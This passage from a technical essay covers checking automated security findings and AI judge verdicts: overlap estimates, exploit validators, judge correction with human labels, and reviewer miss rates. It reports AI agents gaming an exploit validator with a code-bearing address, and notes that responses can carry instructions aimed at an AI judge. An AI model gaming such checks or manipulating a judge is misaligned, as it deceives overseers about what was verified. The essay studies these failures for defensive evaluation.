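False findings also make the estimate too high. If each tool in the example had reported as many false findings as valid ones, with no false ones in common, the raw counts would give 80 × 60 / 12 = 400 flaws, four times the correct estimate.

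*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers used a text search to estimate how often files in the proof use statements from other files, then compared the result with a complete record of those uses. About 18% of the text matches were wrong, which made the estimate 22% too high. Its 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930, while the true number was 74,660. The interval was narrow because the sample was large, but it did not account for false matches.

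Low agreement between tools can therefore mean that they have missed many flaws or reported many false ones. The security company Contrast ran three AI scanners on the same code, and they agreed on 5% of findings, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*. If two tools each report 100 findings and have 10 in common, they agree on about 5% of the 190 distinct findings. If all 190 are valid, the formula gives 1,000 flaws, of which the tools have missed 810. If only the 10 shared findings are valid, it gives 10 flaws and no misses.

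Contrast sells security products, so it has an interest in AI scanners looking unreliable. Contrast also reported that one scanner, run three times on identical code, reproduced only 17% of its findings. Much of the disagreement between scanners may therefore be variation from run to run.

Snyk (2026), another security vendor, ran Claude models repeatedly on small test programs and found that this variation was concentrated in findings that did not match those of its own scanner. The matching findings were stable, but 80 of the 161 others appeared in only one of five identical runs. A finding that appears only once could be a false alarm or a real flaw that the model rarely notices.

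To find out which explanation is right, a team can review a random sample of the findings that only one tool reported. If most are valid, the tools have probably missed many more flaws. If most are false, they largely explain the low agreement, and the team should remove the false findings before using the overlap to estimate how many flaws the tools missed.

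## When a machine checks the machine

The Mythos report on curl listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", and the maintainers accepted one of them. The meaning of "confirmed" depends on the method used. A program can carry out the claimed attack and check for its physical effect, apply a fixed rule to the text of an output, or prompt a language model for a judgment.

### Testing the physical effect

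A memory-error detector watches a program as it runs and raises an alarm when the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. If an input sets off the detector, the error is real, even if the AI explains it badly. Carlini and colleagues call one such tool, AddressSanitizer, a "perfect crash oracle". In an earlier test, Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports of bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all were true positives.

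*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counts 22 vulnerabilities among the 112 reports. Mozilla rated 14 of those vulnerabilities as high severity. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), a Mozilla engineer said that Claude had also found dozens of bugs with no direct security risk. Claude then tried several hundred times to turn the bugs into working attacks and succeeded in two cases. Both attacks worked only because the researchers had removed Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do after breaking in.

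The detector shows that a memory error happened, but not whether an attacker could cause it on a user's computer or what they would gain. It also can't detect flaws that leave memory intact, such as a missing permission check.

XBOW's exploit validators, such as the planted secret described earlier, cover some of those other flaws. Dolan-Gavitt describes another validator for database injection, where an attacker slips their own commands into a database query. The agent has to supply two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five. Ordinary code sends both and measures the difference.

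A validator proves only what it tests, and agents find the gaps. One XBOW validator opened a web address and checked whether the attacker's code ran in the browser. It did not check what kind of address it was given, so an agent submitted one that was itself a line of code. The code ran even though the target website had no flaw. Planted secrets resist this kind of cheating better because they cannot be guessed.

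A stricter validator rejects some real findings. An agent that claims it can read any file on a server could offer as proof a request that returns the server's password file. This proof is easy to fake by accident, as when one agent presented the password file from its own machine. XBOW could instead require a script that fetches any file by name, but some real flaws would fail that test. Other flaws, such as one customer being able to open another's records, are hard to test automatically.

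### Rules and opinions

A text rule checks whether an output contains certain words, such as an agreeable opening or the start of a numbered list. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it shows only that the words are there. Rules vary widely in quality. One way to compare them is by likelihood ratio, a checker's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. The crude scorer in the opening example had a ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, while the lexical matcher tested on 1,040 real responses had a ratio of about 31.

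A language model acting as a judge can recognise when a response quotes a harmful phrase in order to refuse it. But its verdict shows only how that model classified the text under the instructions it was given. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Noumi and colleagues warn that a response may also contain an instruction addressed to the judge. The judge therefore has to receive the response as material to assess, not as part of its own instructions.

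Asking a model to re-check its own findings is a weak version of the same test. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), 24 combinations of model and software searched the same production code, and each model then reviewed its own findings in a separate session. The researchers used this review only as a filter, since a model can reject a real finding. They required a working demonstration before reporting anything to a maintainer.

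### What a second check adds

Multiplying the odds that a finding is real by a checker's likelihood ratio gives the odds after the checker has flagged it. In the opening example, 5% of attacks succeeded, which is odds of 5 to 95. The scorer's ratio of 3 raises these to 15 to 95, or 14%. If another scorer of the same quality checks everything that was flagged, and the two make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply:

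5/95 × 3 × 3 = 45/95, or 32%

Noumi and colleagues calculate that a better second judge, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, would raise precision to 57%. Each extra check also discards some real successes. The table shows the results for 1,000 attacks, 50 of which succeeded.

| Second check | Flags left | Real successes among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 45 | 14% |
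| Equal and independent | 126 | 41 | 32% |
| Equal, but copies the first verdict half the time | 228 | 43 | 19% |
| Better and independent | 67 | 38 | 57% |

Most of the gain disappears if the checkers tend to be wrong about the same cases, as the third row shows. If the second checker always copied the first, there would be no gain. Noumi and colleagues say that two prompts to the same model are just "one detector with extra latency".

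Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. Accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a better judge may not be more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and combining the two kinds brought only small gains.

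*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the most direct evidence for attacks on AI models. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models. A first judge picked out the responses it considered harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of those. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them (22%) were really harmful. (It prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer, which fits the counts.)

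Four other judges then assessed a set of these responses, half harmful and half harmless. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that such judges are little better than a coin flip. That conclusion is too strong for judges in general, because one language model had already misjudged every harmless response in the set. But the result is a fair measure of what a second judge adds after a first. If both kinds of error are equally common, 57% accuracy means a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which would raise the 14% in the example to 17%.

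Agreement among judges did not help much either. On some types of request the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. Franco's rule that four of five models must agree before an attack counts as a success therefore gives weaker protection than four independent votes would.

A second check is more useful if it uses a different kind of evidence. A memory-error detector doesn't rely on a language model's interpretation of the code, so running the program with a detector after a model has reviewed the code probably adds far more than a second model's review.

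### When the evidence is false

A checker can also err by relying on false information. Some security systems give a language model notes from a static analyser, a conventional program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when those notes are wrong. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Liu and Gao kept the code the same and changed the notes. Some notes were true, some claimed that a missing safety check was present, and others claimed that an existing check was missing.

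False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes raised accuracy by about 2 points, which could have been chance.

Rewording the analyser's notes as claims to verify seemed to solve the problem on one set of functions but failed on a new set. It worked better to have the model check each note in a separate step and then show it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes falsely said code was safe. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The experiment covered only single C and C++ functions, without the surrounding program. Still, it suggests that a team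 should verify an analyser's statements that code is safe, as well as its warnings, before a model sees them.

Agents that attack a running system have a similar problem, because their evidence comes from the target. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a deliberately vulnerable web shop in 225 matched pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, a program between the agent and the shop altered certain responses. The vulnerability was still there, and the agent could still prove it in at least one other way.

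When the program replaced the sign of a successful database injection with an error message or an empty result, the agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the unaltered runs, but no model produced a properly supported report of the flaw. When the program removed a piece of evidence from only one response, the agents still obtained that evidence in 45 of 75 runs, and in 44 of those 45 they reported it with adequate support.

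A long record of activity is poor evidence that an agent verified anything. Repeating the same injection would not have exposed the deception, because the program altered the response every time. A reviewer with access to the shop's records could have seen that the attack had worked.

### Correcting a judge with 300 human labels

A team that only needs an overall success rate can use a judge that makes mistakes, as long as the team measures those mistakes. Suppose a team runs 20,000 attacks on a model and the judge marks 30% of them as successful. People then label a random sample of 300 attacks.

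| | People: succeeded | People: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: succeeded | 66 | 30 | 96 |
| Judge: failed | 3 | 201 | 204 |
| Total | 69 | 231 | 300 |

In this sample, the judge's success rate is 32% and the people's is 23%, so the judge overstates success by 9 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this excess from the judge's rate on the full set:

estimate = judge's rate on all attacks − (judge's rate in sample − people's rate in sample)

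= 30% − (32% − 23%) = 21%

Its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (*d* − *b*²)/*n*)

where *p* is the judge's rate on all *N* attacks, *n* is the number of labels, *d* is the share of the sample on which the judge and the people disagree (33 of 300, or 11%), and *b* is the judge's excess of 9 points. This gives a 95% margin of 3.7 points. The 300 labels alone would give 23% with a margin of 4.8, and the team would need about 500 labels to get down to 3.7 without the judge. The gain comes from using the labels only to estimate the judge's errors, which vary less from case to case than the outcomes themselves.

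The Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, starts from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that the judge correctly calls failed. The judge's rate is a mixture of real successes it catches and failures it wrongly flags:

judge's rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

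The sensitivity is 66/69, or 95.7%, and the specificity is 201/231, or 87.0%. The estimate is therefore 0.170/0.827, or 20.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the estimate's uncertainty that allows for error in both measured rates. The margin here is about 4.4 percentage points.

By the same equation, this judge's uncorrected success rate would be 13% even if no attack succeeded. The uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below about 75% and too low when it is above that.

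| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.6 points |
| 300 human labels alone | 23% | ±4.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20.6% | ±4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 21% | ±3.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 21.7% | ±3.2 |

The uncorrected judge has by far the smallest margin and the worst estimate, because 20,000 verdicts measure the judge's opinion very precisely.

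The tuned version in the last row decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = people's rate in sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all attacks − judge's rate in sample)

With *λ* at 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with *λ* at 0 the judge's verdicts have no effect on the estimate. The best value here is 0.66. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simpler calculation gives almost the same result. Human reviewers confirmed 66 of the 96 attacks that the judge marked as successful and found 3 successes among the 204 it marked as failed, so the simpler estimate is 30% × 66/96 + 70% × 3/204, or 21.7%.

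Tuning matters most when successes are rare and the judge is poor. If the true success rate is 5%, 300 labels alone would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Adding the crude scorer from the opening example through ordinary prediction-powered inference would widen the margin to 5.2 points, because the scorer's errors vary more than the outcomes do. The tuned version would give a margin of 2.4 points, barely better than the labels alone, so a team might as well ignore a judge this poor.

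### Which assumptions each correction needs

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how or why the judge errs, but it does assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of those the estimate covers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under that assumption, the method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

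Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled set as in the full set. Lee and colleagues prefer this method because it allows the mix of successes and failures to differ between the two. Suppose the team reuses its 300 labels for a new batch in which only 5% of attacks succeed. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it will report a success rate of 17.1%. Rogan-Gladen correctly turns this into 5%, while subtracting the old 9 points gives 8.1%.

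This also lets a team choose how many real successes and failures to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two. But in practice, the team doesn't know which attacks succeeded until people have labelled them.

### Choosing which cases people label

Labels are more informative where the judge is likely to be wrong. In the example, the judge was wrong about 31% of the attacks it called successful and only 1.5% of those it called failed. If people labelled 187 random attacks from the first group and 113 from the second, and the team weighted the results accordingly, the margin of error would fall to about 2.5 points with the same 300 labels.

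Active inference extends this to individual cases. Each case *i* gets its own chance *π*ᵢ of human review, and the estimate is the average, over all cases, of

judge's verdict + (people's label − judge's verdict) / *π*ᵢ

The second term counts only for cases people labelled. Dividing by *π*ᵢ makes up for similar cases that nobody labelled, as in the Horvitz-Thompson method. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) traces the approach to work by Zrnic and Candès in 2024 and mentions a version that uses a language model's stated confidence to choose cases. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also accounts for the cost of each label, so people label a case only when the expected gain in accuracy is worth the expense.

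A team can also choose cases to measure how closely a judge's scores follow people's. *Metric Match* (2026) does this by using scores from several models to pick texts for labelling.

As in any weighted sample, every case needs some chance of selection, even if the judge is certain about it. A rule based on confidence would seldom send a person confident errors like those that language models shared with the decision model.

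Teams may also want to stop labelling once the estimate looks precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee if they do, for the same reason that checking results repeatedly undermines a fixed acceptance plan. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method whose intervals stay valid whenever the team stops, and which still uses the model's verdicts to guide which cases people check.

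### When the correction fails

Both corrections give wrong answers if the judge errs differently on new cases than on the labelled ones. Suppose the team tries a new attack that succeeds 20.6% of the time, as the old ones did, but produces stranger responses. The judge now counts 25% of the failures as successes, up from 13%, and puts the success rate at 39.5%. With the old labels, Rogan-Gladen gives 32% and prediction-powered inference gives 30.5%, so the new attack wrongly appears about 50% more effective than the old ones.

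A judge that is equally accurate on two AI systems can still make one look easier to break than the other. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which attacks on each system succeed 50% of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On average, the judge reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This would happen if it caught 76% of successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures on the first system, but caught 90% of successes and wrongly flagged 30% of failures on the second. The paper also mentions a real case in which judges often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

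The damage grows as the judge gets worse, because Rogan-Gladen divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or Youden's *J*. In the worked example *J* is 0.83, so the division barely enlarges an error. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's *J* was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Fiedler found a case where sharing one set of human labels between the two models made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the true value.

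Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise want the judge's performance reported for each target and each type of attack. This requires a lot of labeling. With four models and five attacks, 300 labels for each combination come to 6,000.

Some attacks work in a way that makes the judge's errors more likely to count as successes. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 100 tries on a model that never produces a harmful response have a 63% chance of yielding at least one false success. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but the lowest after correction. The paper recommends collecting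 several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

That correction multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, because people had labelled only responses a judge had flagged. It removes false successes but can't restore missed ones. In the worked example, it would leave out about 200 successful attacks among the 14,000 the judge marked as failed.

Labelling cases chosen for convenience can do more harm. If the team had labelled 300 easy cases and found only 10 false successes and 1 missed success, prediction-powered inference would have moved the estimate from 30% to 27%, with a misleadingly small margin of error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* lists representative sampling and stable judge behaviour among the assumptions of its auditing method, and neither is safe to assume when attackers keep changing their methods. Both corrections also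 treat the human labels as correct, so a mistake that reviewers make consistently will bias the estimate.

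## How often reviewers are wrong

Human reviewers accept some of the machine's wrong verdicts and object to some correct ones. The reviewer miss rate, which is the share of wrong verdicts that a reviewer accepts, is well above zero even for reviewers who work alone and have no machine to defer to.

### Skill and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons a reviewer might miss a wrong verdict. The reviewer may be poor at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, or may require very strong evidence before objecting. The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the verdict is wrong. Wrong verdicts produce more of this evidence on average, but some right verdicts produce more than some wrong ones, so the reviewer sets a threshold and objects when the evidence exceeds it.

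The distance between the groups, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct verdicts the reviewer objects to. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645.

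*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) applies the theory to people who check automated work. In one of its simulated examples, reviewers without an automated checker catch 50% of errors and wrongly object to 5% of correct items, which gives a d′ of 1.645. If the same reviewers wrongly object to 20% of correct items, they catch 79% of errors with no gain in skill. The table applies this d′ to 10,000 verdicts, 100 of which are wrong.

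| False-alarm rate | Wrong verdicts caught | Right verdicts objected to | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 5% | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 1% | 25 | 99 | 20% |

A reviewer in the first row would raise more than 2,000 objections, and about one in 26 of them would be correct. After a week of this, most people would become more cautious about objecting and so miss more errors.

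The usual d′ assumes that both groups are equally spread out, which is often untrue. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, for example, Buser (2023) found that airport screeners' d′ seemed to improve when threats were rare, but a related measure that allows for unequal spread showed that they had mainly changed their threshold. A d′ measured at one error rate may therefore be inaccurate at another.

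### What security reviewers miss

Thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as signal detection theory predicts if people differ in their thresholds for reporting a problem as well as in skill.

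In another experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many of those who had missed the flaw found it once they were warned it was there, so they had the knowledge but had not applied it. Another 60 couldn't find it even after the warning.

These developers had to search for flaws, which is harder than checking a report that names the file and line. Their results are a better guide to how people review "nothing found" and "harmless" verdicts than to how they review specific findings.

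People who score severity professionally are inconsistent too. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey in which 196 users of CVSS, the standard severity scale, were asked to score four vulnerabilities each. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said that the attack came over the network and 30% that it was local. For one in Adobe Acrobat, about 40% said network and 60% local. The majority answer matched the official guidance both times, but 30% of the participants had never read the documentation.

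Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave a different severity. If that figure counts everyone who changed at least one of the four ratings, a one in four chance of changing each rating would be enough to produce it. Wunder and colleagues also chose vulnerability types that experts had called contentious, so ordinary cases probably cause less disagreement. Still, a reviewer who disagrees with a machine's severity rating might also disagree with their own earlier rating.

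### Measuring agreement

Without known answers, a team can at least check whether two reviewers agree. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, as it was for the program that always answered "failed". Cohen's kappa (*κ*) corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each gave as many "valid" and "invalid" verdicts as they actually did, but assigned them at random.

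Suppose two reviewers independently judge a batch of 1,000 findings, and each correctly classifies 90% of the valid findings and 90% of the invalid ones. The table shows the expected results when half the findings are invalid and when 2% are.

| | Half invalid | 2% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Both say invalid | 410 | 26 |
| Both say valid | 410 | 794 |
| They disagree | 180 | 180 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
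| Chance agreement | 50% | 79.5% |
| *κ* | 0.64 | 0.12 |

In the first batch, *κ* is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.64. In the second, each reviewer calls 116 findings invalid, so chance agreement is 0.116² + 0.884², or 79.5%, and *κ* drops to 0.12. The reviewers are equally good in both batches, so it would be wrong to conclude from the lower *κ* that the second pair were careless.

The low value does provide some information. Each reviewer rejects 116 findings in the second batch, and 98 of those are valid, so a rejection there is weak evidence that a finding is invalid. Reporting agreement separately for each verdict is clearer. When one reviewer says "valid", the other agrees 90% of the time, but when one says "invalid", the other agrees only 22% of the time. None of these figures show mistakes that both reviewers make.

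### Why rare errors get through

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and much of the research on it follows a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. In laboratory searches where at most 10% of the images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

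The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists, spreading them over nine months so that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, when half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 missed earlier.

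The radiologists knew that the second setting was a test, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The false-alarm rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the test. That difference could be due to chance, but a higher threshold would be expected to lower the rate.

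The security version of this experiment is much smaller. Sawyer and Hancock had people handle 300 e-mails each in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Kaspersky, a security company, notes that the study had only 33 participants, all students. If a third of them were in the 1% group, that group's result depends on about 33 attacks, three per person.

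Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people get worse at spotting the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. Similarly, a reviewer of machine verdicts should become more likely to miss each error as the tool improves and errors become rarer. But a better tool still leaves fewer errors overall. At the radiologists' miss rates, a tool that got half of 10,000 verdicts wrong would leave 600 errors after review, and one that got 1% wrong would leave 30. That is a 20-fold drop in remaining errors from a 50-fold drop in the tool's errors.

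Reviewers can also have a low overall error rate and still miss most errors of a rare kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Likewise, a security reviewer who often sees misread crash reports may catch most of them but often miss a rarer error, such as a forged certificate wrongly marked "harmless".

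The effect also works in reverse. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, cites a simulated baggage search in which people raised more false alarms when 98% of bags contained a target. A reviewer who has just rejected twenty false successes in a row from a poor automated judge may be too quick to reject a real one.

### Rarity and fatigue

Fatigue over a long watch is a separate problem from the prevalence effect, which appears even when people can look at each image for as long as they like. In classic vigilance experiments, people watch a screen for signals so brief that a moment's distraction is enough to miss one, and their performance often declines after 15 to 20 minutes.

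*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports an experiment in which the total number of targets stayed the same, but one type was more common than the other. People missed more of the rarer type, which a general loss of alertness can't explain.

Buser had 71 professional screeners inspect X-ray images for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group got worse at detecting threats, though those without breaks reported more distress. In a four-month trial at an airport, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, and their detection rate fell over a session only when they were going through images quickly. Breaks may therefore help reviewers feel better without reducing their errors.

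### From seconds to hours

Most of this research involves decisions that take seconds or minutes, while a security reviewer may spend an afternoon on one finding. Cox (2026) writes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they say that one is present, and they give up searching sooner. A security reviewer who has confirmed 200 findings in a row might likewise explain away an odd result in the 201st, or stop after one failed attempt to show that a flaw rated harmless is exploitable.

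A fingerprint experiment comes closer to technical review because it involves deliberate comparison. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) had 224 people, about half of them forensic science students and the rest novices, compare 100 pairs of prints. When half the pairs came from different people, participants wrongly called 45% of those pairs a match. When only 10% of the pairs came from different people, they wrongly called 70% of them a match. Their ability to distinguish matches from non-matches (d′) did not change significantly, but their threshold for calling a match did. The students were as susceptible to this effect as the novices, and having to rate the similarity of five areas of each print before deciding made no difference.

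These were students and novices doing a hard task, at about half a minute per pair, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about experts. The threshold shift is more likely to carry over, since it has appeared among both professionals and beginners in baggage screening, mammogram reading and fingerprint comparison. Unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram, however, a security reviewer can often run the program to see whether it crashes. The shift is probably weakest where a test can settle the question and strongest where the reviewer has to judge whether a flaw matters. No experiment seems to have varied the error rate in security reviews lasting hours, so nobody knows how large the shift is in them.

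### A larger sample for an imperfect reviewer

A team can adjust the 299-verdict plan for the errors that its reviewer misses. If 1% of verdicts are wrong and the reviewer misses 30% of those, each check has a 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.7% chance of exposing an error. For 95% confidence, the plan then needs

0.993ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.993 = 426.5

or 427 verdicts, all of which the reviewer accepts. The table gives the result for other miss rates, along with the risk of keeping to the original 299.

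| Reviewer miss rate | Chance that a batch with 1% errors passes 299 checks | Checks needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 299 |
| 12% | 7% | 339 |
| 30% | 12% | 427 |
| 46% | 20% | 554 |
| 70% | 41% | 998 |

The 12% and 30% are the radiologists' two miss rates, and the 46% comes from an experiment described in the next section. Estimated error rates need the same correction for missed errors. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and find that 2% of a sample is wrong, the true error rate is about 2.9%.

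The larger sample is large enough only if the reviewer misses no more than 30% of the errors *in this batch*. If a new version of the tool mainly makes mistakes that the reviewer can't recognise, even 10,000 checks could find no errors.

The miss rate is itself an estimate, so a cautious team would use the upper end of its confidence interval. A reviewer who missed 6 of 20 known errors has an observed miss rate of 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 15% to 52%. At 52%, the plan needs 623 checks. If the reviewer missed 30 of 100, the upper end would be 40% and the plan would need 498 checks.

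Reviewers can also err by objecting to correct verdicts. A reviewer who does this for just 1% of them would fail a perfect batch about 99% of the time under the 427-verdict plan, so someone else has to check each objection before it counts as an error.

### Second reviewers and reproduction

In independent double review, two people judge each case without seeing each other's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error 9% of the time. The acceptance plan then needs 328 verdicts, which take 656 reviews, while a single reviewer could reach the same confidence with 427. Enlarging the sample therefore takes fewer reviews when the aim is to accept a batch. A second reviewer is more useful when the team will act on each finding and wants to catch individual errors.

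Whether misses are unrelated depends on their cause. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite an experiment in which people looked for a letter T among Ls. Missing it once barely changed the chance of missing it in the same picture again, so a second look would help. The seven missed cancers that all six radiologists later found also suggest lapses rather than a lack of skill. But the 60 developers who couldn't find a flaw after a warning lacked some skill or knowledge that another developer with the same training might also lack. If both reviewers miss the same error, the third person never sees it and can't correct it.

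The reviewers need to work separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly. Growns and colleagues report that explicit warnings have largely failed too.

Requiring reviewers to reproduce every finding is more promising. A reviewer who has to reproduce a crash can't accept a false report just because the last 200 were true. This protects against false findings, but when an assessment wrongly calls something harmless, the reviewer has nothing to reproduce. Reviewers also still have to rely on their own judgement about severity and reachability.

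### Planting errors

Airports measure screeners' performance with threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons or bombs to the X-ray images of about 1 to 4% of real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the system immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed the added image.

Buser analysed four years of this data from one airport, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million planted images. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But the detection rate was lower in the covert tests, averaging 79.5%, than for planted images. Buser also cites a finding that a third of planted images look unrealistic. The miss rate on planted errors may therefore understate how often reviewers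 miss real ones.

A security team can test its reviewers with flaws that it has already fixed, much as the Airbnb study tested AI models. It can plant a miss by attaching a "harmless" verdict to the code from just before a fix, and a false alarm by attaching a "vulnerable" verdict to the code from just after it. The team should also include cases with correct verdicts, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It has to keep the planted cases out of the acceptance sample and remove them before anyone sends a report to a maintainer.

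Measuring each reviewer this way takes many cases. Buser found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to tell good screeners from weaker ones with even modest reliability. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without give a standard error of about 0.25 for a d′ of 1.645. A screener can check 200 images in about an hour, but 200 security reviews at two hours each would take a reviewer ten weeks. Most teams will have to pool their reviewers' results and measure only the average miss rate.

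Planting test cases also raises prevalence, but at the rates airports use, probably not by enough to improve detection much. The cases that Evans and colleagues planted more than tripled the share of cancers, from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30% of them. Of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only a short burst of frequent targets with feedback worked. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that, in a later experiment with airport screeners, the improvement lasted after threats became rare again. A review team could copy this by starting each session with a practice set in which half the assessments are wrong.

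The burst also increased false alarms, so the team would need time to check more objections. The practice errors have to resemble the errors reviewers need to catch. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* concludes that adding other kinds of target is not a good cure, so a practice set full of misread crash reports would probably do little to help a reviewer notice a missing permission check.

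## Why reviewers defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a reviewer to miss errors they would have caught without the machine.

The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer forwards a false finding because the tool marked it "confirmed". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer skips part of a program because the scanner found nothing there. Accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict has elements of both, since the reviewer follows explicit advice and so misses an attack.

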